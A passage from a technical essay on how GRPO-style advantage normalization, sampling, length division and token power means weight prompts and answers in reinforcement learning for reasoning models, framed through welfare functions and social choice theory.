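Replacement can still help by making batches more consistent. *DAPO* adds its changes to GRPO one at a time, and the last, dynamic sampling, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 42 to 50. The amount of extra sampling depends on how often a group's answers all fail or all succeed. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating three to nine times as many samples per batch, and saving surplus mixed groups for the next batch to recover some of the waste.

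Le and colleagues found a much less favorable trade-off. Their eight-billion-parameter model initially solved about 2% of the problems in a batch, so filling a batch with mixed groups took about 50 times the usual sampling. With the same number of updates as GRPO, dynamic sampling used more than five times as many answers and averaged 49.6% on six maths benchmarks, against 49.9% for GRPO. When they limited it to about 1.5 times as many answers as GRPO, it completed 32 updates instead of 1,056 and averaged 35.1%. On a smaller model and an easier dataset, it scored about two points higher than GRPO, using 2.5 times as many answers. Dynamic sampling seems to suit models that already solve a fair share of their prompts.

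### What the conditional bias means

In mixed groups alone, the group mean is a biased estimate of the pass rate, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, show. Leaving out the silent groups changes its average to

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{k}{G}\,\Big|\,\text{mixed}\right] = \frac{p - p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

At a pass rate of $p = 0.05$ with $G = 8$ answers, the group mean averages 0.149 across mixed groups, those with both correct and incorrect answers. This is about three times the true pass rate, so the baseline is too high and the advantages are too low. For easy prompts the error is reversed, and at $p = 0.5$ it disappears. If $p$ is below $1/G$, the baseline is too high in every mixed group, because each has at least one correct answer and therefore a mean of at least $1/G$. Yang and colleagues conclude that training gives too little credit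 to correct answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to incorrect answers on easy ones.

The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Yang and colleagues state that the group mean is unbiased when groups whose answers all fail or all succeed are included. The mean-centred scheme's average update counts those groups as zeros and still follows the gradient of average accuracy. The shortfall for correct answers is also mostly harmless, because it is the same factor of 7/8 that separates Dr. GRPO from RLOO at every pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.05, for example, a correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.83 instead of 0.95.

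Incorrect answers on the same prompt have an average advantage of −0.145 in mixed groups, compared with −0.05 across all groups. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) presents a version of this as a flaw in dynamic sampling, which amplifies the average penalty on wrong answers without limit as $p$ approaches zero but barely changes the reward for correct ones. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled without strengthening the right ones. However, dynamic sampling doesn't change the advantages within any mixed group. With one correct answer in eight, the correct answer's advantage is as large as the other seven's penalties combined, whether or not the program discards groups whose answers all fail or all succeed. The average penalty rises only because it no longer includes the zero advantages from those discarded groups.

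Yang and colleagues propose a correction called HA-DW (History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting). It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's accuracy across batches and multiplies each advantage by a factor proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\pm\left|\frac{k}{G} - C\right|\right)$$

The sign is positive for correct answers to prompts harder than $C$ and for incorrect answers to prompts easier than $C$, and negative for other answers.

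This correction changes the welfare function. With mean-centred advantages, eight answers and $C = 0.5$, the finite-group formula gives gains at success rates near 0 or 1 about 1.4 times the weight of gains at 0.5, so the utilitarian sum becomes closer to GRPO's arcsine. With $C = 0.2$, a gain near 1 counts 1.8 times as much as a gain near 0, and with $C = 0.8$ the ratio is reversed. HA-DW therefore shifts weight towards hard prompts as accuracy rises, whereas FADE shifts it away from them.

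Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.6 to 52.5 for an eight-billion-parameter one. On the MATH500 benchmark, the smaller model gained 3.4 points on the hardest problems and little on the others. The gains could come from the new weights rather than from removing a bias. HA-DW has no effect on silent groups, because it multiplies advantages and theirs are all zero.

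### Choosing prompts and budgets

Engineers can avoid many silent groups by removing very easy and very hard prompts before training. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a filter that keeps only prompts with two to five correct answers out of eight. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 passes this filter 82% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 passes 6% of the time. Without the filter, MaxRL with eight answers gives the harder prompt about three times the marginal weight of the easier one. With the filter, prompts at 0.05 have on average only about a fifth of the weight of prompts at 0.5. A filter that looks like routine data preparation can thus reverse the priority in the advantage formula.

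Such a filter also relies on the model's ability at the start of training, so it may exclude prompts that would have become solvable later. Online selection avoids this. *LEEPS* (2026) describes a method that chooses prompts before sampling any answers and aims to get many mixed groups while still trying prompts whose usefulness is uncertain. Another approach, which *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work, samples prompts in proportion to the variance of their rewards. Under binary rewards, this multiplies the marginal weight by $p(1-p)$, which shifts training further towards prompts with $p$ near 0.5.

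Adaptive budgets sample more answers for prompts where successes are rare. Xiong and colleagues criticize methods that first estimate the pass rate from a few trial answers. These methods often estimate a pass rate of zero for a hard prompt and may then drop it.

One version of the paper's own method keeps a running count of successes and attempts for each prompt, gives older results less weight as the model changes, and adds a small prior count to both. For example, if the prior is one success and one failure, a prompt that fails all eight attempts gets an estimate of 0.1 instead of zero. The program then divides a fixed total of answers among the prompts, with a minimum and a maximum for each. This is closer to redistribution in the ordinary sense than anything in the advantage formulas, because the extra answers for hard prompts are taken from easier ones. The maximum limits this redistribution,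 and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 would need about a thousand answers to produce one success.

*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests using a prompt's history to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A group with more varied answers may include both successes and failures. The paper reports better average and majority-vote scores on maths benchmarks.

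### Updates for unanimous groups

Another simple response is to give every answer an advantage of $-a$ in an all-wrong group and $+a$ in an all-correct group. By the finite-group formula, this adds $a$ to the marginal weight at both ends of the success-rate range, so GRPO's cap becomes $\sqrt{G-1}+a$. It cannot help with a prompt that the model never solves, because every answer would get the same $-a$, and the updates from equal advantages cancel out on average.

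Le and colleagues use a more elaborate version, RL-ZVP, which sets a separate advantage for each token (a word or part of a word). It depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. If $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$, the advantage is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if all answers are correct} \\ -\alpha\,(H_{\max} - H_t) & \text{if all answers are incorrect} \end{cases}$$

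where $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in that answer. Correct answers thus get the most reinforcement at uncertain points, where Le and colleagues expect the important reasoning choices to be. Incorrect answers get the smallest penalties there, which leaves the model free to try those points again.

With the same number of answers as GRPO, RL-ZVP raised the average on the six maths benchmarks from 49.9% to 55.1% for the eight-billion-parameter model and from 31.1% to 33.9% for the smaller one. This is good evidence that unanimous groups can be useful. But the scores are for test problems, so they don't show whether the model learned to solve the training prompts it had always failed. On those prompts, the penalty contains no information about what a correct answer looks like.

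*EchoRL* (2026) focuses on groups in which every answer is correct. It finds the most uncertain reasoning step in any of the correct answers and trains the model to reproduce that answer up to the end of that step. The paper reports improvements of up to 5.61% on benchmarks similar to the training data. This method directs extra training to the prompts on which the model already does best, which can be justified only if good reasoning on easy prompts carries over to harder ones.

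*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes giving higher weights to prompts with low or zero observed success, and finds this particularly useful when training from scratch. If the model cannot solve a prompt at all, however, information about how to solve it has to come from another source. *EchoRL* lists several methods that supply this information, including one that identifies the model's hardest failures and trains it directly on correct solutions. These methods require a person or a stronger model to have already solved the problem.

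## Weights among the answers to a single prompt

When a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, the advantages also determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer. In a group of eight, the differences between answers are largest when only one is correct or only one is incorrect.

| Scheme | One correct answer | Each of the 7 incorrect | One incorrect answer | Each of the 7 correct |
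|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| Standard-deviation | +2.65 | −0.38 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Mean-divided | +7 | −1 | −1 | +0.14 |

The schemes give the same relative advantages within a group but treat rare failures on easy prompts differently. Under the first two, a lone failure gets an advantage equal in magnitude to that of a lone success, and seven times as large as each failure gets in a group with one success. Under the mean-divided scheme, an incorrect answer gets −1 in every mixed group, so failing a prompt the model nearly always solves counts the same as failing one it hardly ever solves.

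At a pass rate of 0.95, about 28% of groups of eight contain exactly one failure. Someone who relies on the model for routine work would want training to correct these slips, which is a reason to prefer the first two schemes. However, some rare failures are right answers that the checker wrongly rejects, for example because it does not recognize their format. In those cases, the same two schemes strongly penalize a right answer.

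### Pushing up successes and pushing down failures

In all three schemes the advantages sum to zero, so the total push toward correct answers equals the total push against incorrect ones. Decugis and colleagues call this sign balance. They tested other balances with AsymGRPO, which divides Dr. GRPO's negative advantages by a constant $\delta$. Failures count double when $\delta = 0.5$, and successes outweigh failures when $\delta$ is above 1.

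On average, the two pushes move the model in the same direction, because making failures less likely makes successes more likely. In the earlier notation, $p\,\nabla_S = -(1-p)\,\nabla_F$. Changing the balance between them therefore changes the length of a prompt's expected update but not its direction.

The change in length still affects the weights between prompts. By the finite-group formula, AsymGRPO's marginal weight is proportional to

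$$(1-p) + \frac{p}{\delta}$$

At $\delta = 0.5$ this rises from 1 for a prompt the model never solves to 2 for one it always solves. Doubling the penalty on failures thus also gives priority to easy prompts, and the objective fails the Pigou–Dalton test at every pass rate. Decugis and colleagues present AsymGRPO as a way to isolate the effect of sign balance, but their experiments also change the priority among prompts.

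In experiments that varied $\delta$ on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, extra weight on successes made entropy collapse as the model converged on a few familiar solutions. Extra weight on failures raised entropy but did not make the solutions more varied. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, the model trained with $\delta = 0.5$ had a pass@100 of 60.5%, against 62.5% for Dr. GRPO. Its single-attempt accuracy was 35.7%, against 37.4%, a difference within the reported error. The lower pass@100 might also come from the extra weight on easy prompts.

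In the proposed explanation for the rise in entropy, each success makes the tokens that the model did not sample slightly less likely, and each failure makes them slightly more likely. These effects cancel when the advantages sum to zero, but when failures have more weight, a small upward push remains on every unsampled token. The push would be negligible under plain gradient descent, but optimizers such as AdamW rescale small, consistent pushes into full-sized steps. Training then raises the probability of the whole unused vocabulary, including words in unrelated languages. The proof covers only a simplified optimizer, but the weights of the trained models are consistent with the explanation. In runs with extra weight on failures, a single direction accounted for about 78% to 96% of the change in the seven-billion-parameter model's output layer, compared with about 62% in balanced runs.

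Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with a balanced update and adding weight to failures only if entropy falls too far. FADE automates this by dividing negative advantages by a $\delta$ that is normally 1 and drops as low as 0.3 when entropy is below a target.

### Dividing by answer length

Each answer has one advantage, but the gradient of its log-probability is a sum over its tokens. The original GRPO divides that sum by the answer's length. If two incorrect answers both have an advantage of −0.775, each token has a weight of −0.00775 in an answer of 100 tokens and −0.000775 in one of 1,000. A long incorrect answer is therefore penalised less per token than a short one. Among correct answers, the division favours shorter ones.

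This division is the "response-level length bias" that Liu and colleagues removed in Dr. GRPO. They argue that it may partly explain why answers kept getting longer while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. They also found the same division in several open-source implementations of PPO, the older method that GRPO simplified.

The evidence on how much the division lengthens answers is mixed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, as the argument predicts. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model trained with the division gave longer answers when it was incorrect than when it was correct. But answers to hard problems tend to be longer and more often wrong, so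 this gap could exist without the division. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect modest in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance, and more serious in a variant called GSPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on successes alone with training on failures alone, and its performance results held without the division.

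Dividing by answer length also changes the weights between prompts. If every answer to a prompt has length $L$, it divides the prompt's marginal weight by $L$. A gain on a problem that takes 4,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as the same gain on one that takes 400. Where harder problems need longer answers, this offsets some or all of the priority that a scheme gives them. *Learning When to Think* (2026) raises a related concern that, in a model that can answer either briefly or at length, dividing by length weakens the training signal for the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

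*DAPO* instead adds up the contributions of all tokens in the group and divides by the group's total number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Every token in a group then has the same weight, whether its answer is long or short. But prompts with long answers still have a larger divisor, so each of their tokens counts for less. Taking the total over a whole batch removes this difference, because all its prompts share one divisor. Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor also removes it across batches. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO's removal of the divisions by length and by standard deviation makes its updates noisier.

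Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *Balanced Aggregation* that averaging over tokens makes the balance between successes and failures depend on their lengths. If the incorrect answers are on average twice as long as the correct ones, the total push against failures, counted by token, is twice the push towards successes. They call this a bias, but with a fixed divisor the sum over tokens is exactly what the policy-gradient identity requires, so the expected update still follows the pass rate. The practical worry, which AsymGRPO raised, is that a net push against failures affects tokens the model never sampled.

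Their remedy averages over tokens separately for correct and incorrect answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. They compared it with the other two rules on two models and two training sets. It had the best final accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but the best peak accuracy in only two. Its lead in final accuracy over the next-best rule was 2.1 percentage points in one of those three comparisons and about 0.3 in the other two. These results don't give a strong reason to prefer any of the three rules on accuracy alone.

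### Power means over tokens

Several methods take a power mean of probability ratios over the tokens of an answer. Training programs often make several updates from one batch, and after the first update the model differs from the one that produced the answers. For each token, the program computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. GRPO multiplies the advantage by the arithmetic mean of these ratios, while GMPO and GSPO use the geometric mean.

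Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *One Ring to Rule Them All*, combine the two in Power-Mean Policy Optimization, or PMPO. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hölder Policy Optimisation*, extend the range in HölderPO (a Hölder mean is another name for a power mean). Both use

$$M_\lambda = \left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \rho_t^{\,\lambda}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where the order $\lambda$ is 1 for GRPO and approaches 0 for the geometric mean. Token $t$'s share of the answer's update is $\rho_t^{\,\lambda}$ divided by the sum of $\rho_j^{\,\lambda}$ over all its tokens. For example, suppose that an answer has four tokens, and the first has become twice as likely since sampling while the others have not changed.

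| Order $\lambda$ | Share of the first token | Share of each other token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 9% |
| 1 (GRPO) | 40% | 20% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 25% | 25% |
| −1 | 14% | 29% |

PMPO sets the order of its power mean for each answer, between 0.01 and 0.99. It moves towards the geometric mean when the probabilities of many tokens have changed so much that the update looks unreliable. HölderPO starts training with a high positive order, which concentrates learning on a few tokens, and reduces it to a low or negative one, which limits noise.

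Chen and colleagues report an average of 54.9% on five maths benchmarks with this schedule, a relative gain of 7.2% over GRPO. With a fixed order of 3, they reached 46.7% on AIME 2024, above a previous best of 43.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is one problem.

Replacing the arithmetic mean over tokens with the geometric mean does not give hard prompts priority, although the same change over prompts does. These methods compute the advantage separately from the mean over tokens, so the order of that mean does not affect the weight that the advantage gives a prompt. At the first update after sampling, every importance ratio is 1, so means of all orders give the same update.

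The shared vocabulary has already caused confusion. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a second method called PMPO, describes GMPO as taking a geometric mean of rewards from several reasoning paths. Such a mean would be zero whenever a single incorrect answer had a reward of zero. The paper's formula for its own method averages over the tokens of one answer, as GMPO and the other PMPO do. All those tokens have the same advantage, so it factors out of the mean.

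### Rare correct answers

A prompt can have several correct answers, and a welfare function of the pass rate does not depend on which of them the model gives. Training might therefore raise the pass rate while the model loses uncommon solutions. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) study how this happens when a group contains no example of a rare solution.

Let $\tau$ be the probability of sampling some rare kind of correct answer. A group of size $G$ changes the model without containing that kind with probability

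$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that no answer is of the rare kind. The other two remove the silent groups.

With a pass rate of $p = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the probability that a group produces an update but misses the rare answer is 45% for groups of two, 72% for five, 66% for eight, 19% for 32 and 4% for 64. Very small groups often produce no update, and large groups usually include the rare answer, so the risk peaks at an intermediate group size that depends on $p$ and $\tau$.

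Suppose that a model gives a common correct answer with probability 0.6, a rare correct answer with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. A group of eight contains six copies of the common answer and two of the wrong one. If each answer has its own parameter, one mean-centred update with a learning rate of 1 raises the pass rate from 0.70 to 0.77 but lowers the rare answer's probability from 0.100 to 0.093. The update leaves the rare answer's parameter unchanged, but its probability falls because the common answer gains more probability than the wrong one loses.

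Larger groups would only partly solve this problem. In the same example, the average update, which an unlimited group would give, still lowers the rare answer's probability to 0.097. The common answer turns up more often, so training strengthens it more.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, observed a similar pattern in a model trained to write computer-checked proofs. They sampled 32 proofs per theorem, ranked them by their probability before training, and found that GRPO almost never made the rarest correct proofs more likely. They then reduced the reward by up to about a quarter for correct proofs that were already likely. Success over many attempts improved, but success at one or two attempts fell slightly. The modified runs also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model, though they found that this change alone did not improve results much.

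Plyusov and colleagues also varied GRPO's group size on Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the results over six maths benchmarks. Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies GRPO's advantages by $(1-k/G)^\gamma$, so it makes smaller updates on prompts with many correct answers.

| Training | Group size | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
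| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

GRPO's pass@256 falls and then recovers as group size increases, and with groups of eight it is below the untrained model's. Plyusov and colleagues also tracked a fixed set of correct answers that were rare before training. These answers lost the most probability with groups of eight and the least with groups of two.

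Still, losing rare answers cannot by itself explain the fall in pass@256. On any one prompt, pass@256 depends only on the total pass rate, not on how many solutions contribute to it. Either the lost methods were the only ones that worked on some test problems, or training lowered the total pass rate on some problems for other reasons. An experiment with mazes supports the second possibility. Each maze had only one correct path, so there were no alternative solutions to lose. Pass@k still fell early in training, but F-GRPO reduced the fall.

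F-GRPO gives every answer in a group the same multiplier, so it changes the weights between prompts and leaves the relative advantages within a group as they were. In seven of the nine settings that they trained on maths, Plyusov and colleagues selected $\gamma = 0.5$. In large groups the marginal weight is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}$$

which is the isoelastic weight with $\eta = 0.5$. F-GRPO thus removes GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts and, in large groups, passes the strict Pigou–Dalton test. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, the same as for the prioritized sampling used for Kimi 1.5.

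Across those nine combinations of three models and three training methods, the change raised pass@256 on maths by 0.3 to 8.1 points and never lowered average pass@1. Part of the gain may come from taking smaller steps. When Plyusov and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight and a learning rate reduced to match F-GRPO's smaller advantages, pass@256 on maths rose from 64.1% to 69.2%, most of the way to F-GRPO's 70.3%. On tests of instruction following, logic and science, the lower learning rate raised pass@256 only from 55.9% to 57.9%, while F-GRPO reached 63.3%. The evidence that the new weights themselves help therefore comes mainly from the tasks outside maths.

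## Graded rewards and the comparison of stakes between prompts

With binary rewards, a right answer beats a wrong one by 1 on every prompt, so no prompt has more at stake than another. When developers train a model to write essays or give advice, they often use graded rewards, with another model scoring each answer on a scale. The best answer may then beat the worst by a wide margin on one prompt and by almost nothing on another. The normalization determines whether that difference between prompts affects training.

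### Wide and narrow gaps

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The standard deviations are 0.408 and 0.041. Dividing each reward's difference from its group mean by the group's standard deviation gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so GRPO gives a gain of 0.05 as much weight as a gain of 0.5.

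The table adds a group with rewards of 0, 0.05 and 0.1, which has the same narrow gaps but starts from zero. It also adds batch-wide normalization, which subtracts the mean of all the rewards in a batch and divides by their standard deviation. Here the batch consists of the three groups. Each entry is the advantage of the group's best answer.

| Rewards | Mean-centred | Standard-deviation | Mean-divided | Batch-wide |
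|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.22 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.22 | 1.00 | −0.78 |

Suppose the responses to one prompt earn rewards of 0, 0.05 and 0.1, and the responses to another earn 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean-centred scheme preserves the tenfold difference in the gaps between rewards. The mean-divided scheme divides each gap by the group's average reward, so both prompts get the same advantages.

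Batch-wide normalization gives the best answer in the bottom row a negative advantage, because that answer scores below the batch average. In a large batch this only adds noise, because the batch mean is a nearly constant baseline. The gaps from best answer to worst are 3.14, 0.31 and 0.31, in the same proportions as under the mean-centred scheme, so the weights remain utilitarian. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps those weights with less noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* that this worked better than dividing by the group's own standard deviation.

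Weng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the division and again without it, multiplying the mean-centred advantages by 6 in the second case to keep them at a similar size. The runs looked alike at first, but the one without the division later improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The IFEval result is more informative, because the mean-centred scheme directly optimizes the average reward and one would expect it to do well on training reward. Weng and colleagues call this a diagnostic experiment, and it covers only one model and one grader.

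Grading noise is one reason to distrust small gaps in reward. Weng and colleagues scored 16 answers to each of 100 prompts ten times. An answer's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time, and 11.8% of the time when the reward included automatic checks of explicit requirements such as length. If a gap of 0.05 is within the grader's error, dividing by the standard deviation inflates that error to the size of a real difference.

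Dividing by the standard deviation also means that training on graded rewards has no fixed objective. Let $V$ be the expected reward on a prompt. In large groups, the mean-centred update follows $\nabla V$ and the mean-divided update follows $\nabla \log V$, but the standard-deviation update follows $\nabla V/\sigma$. With binary rewards, $\sigma$ depends only on the pass rate, so GRPO's weights integrate to the arcsine. With graded rewards, two models can have the same $V$ but different values of $\sigma$, so the weight $1/\sigma$ is not a function of $V$ alone.

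Suppose that a prompt has answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. A model might raise $V$ from 0.4 to 0.6 while mostly giving the middle answer, with $\sigma$ at 0.2. It might then fall back to 0.4 while giving only the best and worst answers, with $\sigma$ near 0.5. Under GRPO's weights, the rise counts as a gain of 0.2/0.2, or 1, and the fall as a loss of only about 0.4. Switching between the two styles at a constant $V$ adds nothing, so the model could repeat this loop and gain about 0.6 each time. A function of the model's parameters must return to the same value when the parameters do, so no welfare function has these weights.

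### What each scheme treats as comparable

Graders can use a scale differently without disagreeing about quality. Suppose a prompt's rewards change from $r$ to $ar + b$, with $a$ positive, because its grader has become more generous or uses more of the scale. Subtracting the group mean removes $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation then removes $a$, so GRPO's advantages stay the same. Mean-centred advantages stay the same only if $a = 1$, and mean-divided advantages only if $b = 0$. Batch-wide advantages stay the same only if $a$ and $b$ are the same for every prompt.

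Social choice theory similarly classifies welfare functions by whether their rankings stay the same when people's well-being is measured on a different but equally valid scale. Amartya Sen, Kevin Roberts, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers studied this question from 1970 onwards. When less can be compared between people, a function's rankings must stay the same under more changes of scale.

| What is comparable | Functions that survive | Matching scheme |
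|---|---|---|
| Units, but not zeros | Utilitarian sum | Mean-centred |
| Zeros, but not units | Nash product | Mean-divided |
| Units and zeros | Sum, maximin, Gini and others | Batch-wide |
| Neither | Only dictatorship, under Arrow's conditions | Standard-deviation |

When people's utility scales share a unit but not a zero, one can compare gains but not levels. Moving one person's zero adds the same constant to every option's total, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same, but it can change who counts as worst off, and with it the maximin ranking. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that, given equal treatment of individuals and a few standard conditions, the sum is the only function whose ranking never depends on where the zeros are set.

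When each person's payoffs have a meaningful zero but are measured in different units, multiplying one person's payoffs by $a$ multiplies the Nash product by $a$ for every option, so the ranking of options does not change. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives a two-player game in which the best possible total payoff is 3/2 of the total the players reach when each acts selfishly. Tripling one player's payoffs changes this ratio to 13/8, even though it does not change how anyone plays. The same ratio for the product of the payoffs is 9/4 in both cases.

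The mean-divided scheme also needs a genuine zero. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains models on a task that scores calls to external tools from −3 to 3. If two answers on such a scale score −2 and −1, the mean is −1.5, and dividing by it gives the better answer an advantage of −0.33, so training would make that answer less likely.

Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, a study of road tolls, that the whole isoelastic family of welfare functions can be used when each person's welfare has a fixed zero and everyone's is measured in a common unit. Changing that unit for everyone, like converting all incomes from dollars to cents, does not change the functions' rankings. A developer who divides by a power of the mean other than 0 or 1 therefore relies on both a common unit and a genuine zero.

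If neither units nor zeros are comparable, rescaling one person's numbers can make their gain larger than anyone else's loss, so only the direction of each change is meaningful, as in voting. Sen showed that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies in this case, and that the only rule that meets Arrow's conditions always follows a single individual. GRPO allows every prompt its own unit and zero, yet no single prompt determines the update. It avoids the theorem by violating the condition that the ranking of two options must not depend on which other options are available, because the standard deviation it uses depends on every answer in the group.

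### Equal say

The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended dividing by the standard deviation as a way to make decisions under moral uncertainty. When someone is unsure which moral theory is right, the theories may value options on scales with no common unit. The three philosophers argue that dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation gives every theory equal influence, so that none dominates just because its values are more spread out.

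GRPO equalizes the prompts' influence in a similar sense. In any group with unequal rewards, the squared advantages add up to $G$, however wide or narrow the gaps. To see what the division removes, consider a small change to the model, and let $s$ be the rate at which it raises the log-probability of an answer. The expected reward then rises at the rate

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, s) = \sigma_r\,\sigma_s\,\rho$$

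where $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the rewards, $\sigma_s$ measures how much the change alters the model's answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $r$ and $s$. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ takes out the stakes and leaves the other two factors.

Relative utilitarianism gives people an equal say by equalizing the range of their utilities instead of the variance. It rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then adds them up. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave it an axiomatic basis in 1999. Binary rewards already run from 0 to 1 on every prompt that has both a right and a wrong answer, so rescaling changes nothing. Relative utilitarianism therefore leads to the mean-centred scheme rather than to GRPO, which follows from equal variance.

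Weng and colleagues' rewards also rely on equal ranges. They combine a score against criteria written for the prompt, an overall mark and any automatic checks, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so full marks are worth the same on every prompt. Training that leaves out the standard deviation therefore responds to the grader's scale, which may or may not reflect the real stakes.

Giving every prompt's advantages equal variance erases real differences in stakes. A question about a drug dose, with answers ranging from safe to dangerous, gets the same total influence as a request for a birthday rhyme whose versions barely differ. Normalization also creates an abrupt jump. Three rewards of 0.5 produce advantages of zero, but rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5001 produce full-sized advantages, unless the small constant that many programs add to the standard deviation is large enough to damp them.

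The spread also depends on which answers the program samples. With rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, the best answer's advantage exceeds the worst one's by 2.45. If the group also contains an answer worth 0, that difference falls to 0.46. Moral theories are at least applied to a common list of options, whereas the answers to a prompt come from the model in training. As the model becomes more consistent on a prompt, the standard deviation shrinks and a given gain on that prompt gets more weight.

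A developer who mainly distrusts the graders' scales could estimate the spread of each prompt's rewards once, from a fixed set of answers by several models. This estimate would correct for graders' habits without depending on the latest sample, but it would still remove real differences in stakes.

### Ranks instead of amounts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, return to binary rewards and weight a prompt according to where its pass rate stands among the others. Let $F(p)$ be the share of recent prompts with a pass rate of $p$ or less, and let $f(p)$ be the density of prompts at $p$. CurveRL maximizes the average of $\log F(p)$, treating $F$ as fixed during each update, so the marginal weight is

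$$w(p) = \frac{f(p)}{F(p)}$$

A small gain therefore counts in proportion to the number of prompts it overtakes, divided by the number already at or below that level.

This weighting stays the same when the same increasing function is applied to every pass rate. If every $p$ becomes $p^2$, a small gain becomes $2p$ times as large, but the density of prompts is divided by the same factor and the ranks don't change. The weights under average accuracy do change, because maximizing the average of $p^2$ gives a gain at 0.9 nine times the weight of a gain at 0.1. Sun and colleagues use MaxRL with squared pass rates as their counterexample, but squaring only doubles all of MaxRL's weights, which halving the learning rate would undo.

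Ranks are relative, so they cannot measure overall progress. If $F$ always matched the current model, the average of $\log F$ would be −1 no matter how good the model was. CurveRL avoids this by taking $F$ from a window of earlier batches, ten by default, so the objective changes during training.

Economists also use ranks in welfare functions, but these functions still depend on the amount of well-being each person has. The Gini welfare function orders people from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's well-being by a weight that decreases along that order. For five people, the weights are in the ratio 9 : 7 : 5 : 3 : 1. A related function in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) averages the outcomes of the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of a population. It equals the ordinary mean at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches maximin as $\alpha$ shrinks. Changing the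 unit or zero point for everyone does not alter how either function ranks distributions, but other increasing transformations can.

Gini weights always favour the worse off, but CurveRL's may not, because they also depend on the density of pass rates. Suppose the window holds 85 mixed groups of eight answers, of which 30 have one correct answer, 30 have seven, and five have each number in between. With a simple histogram, a group's weight is proportional to the number of groups with the same number of correct answers, divided by the number with that many or fewer. This ratio is 1 for groups with one correct answer, 5/45 or 0.11 for those with four, and 30/85 or 0.35 for those with seven. Nearly solved prompts thus get about three times the weight of prompts the model solves half the time. If pass rates were spread evenly, the density would be constant and the weight would be $1/p$, as in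 MaxRL.

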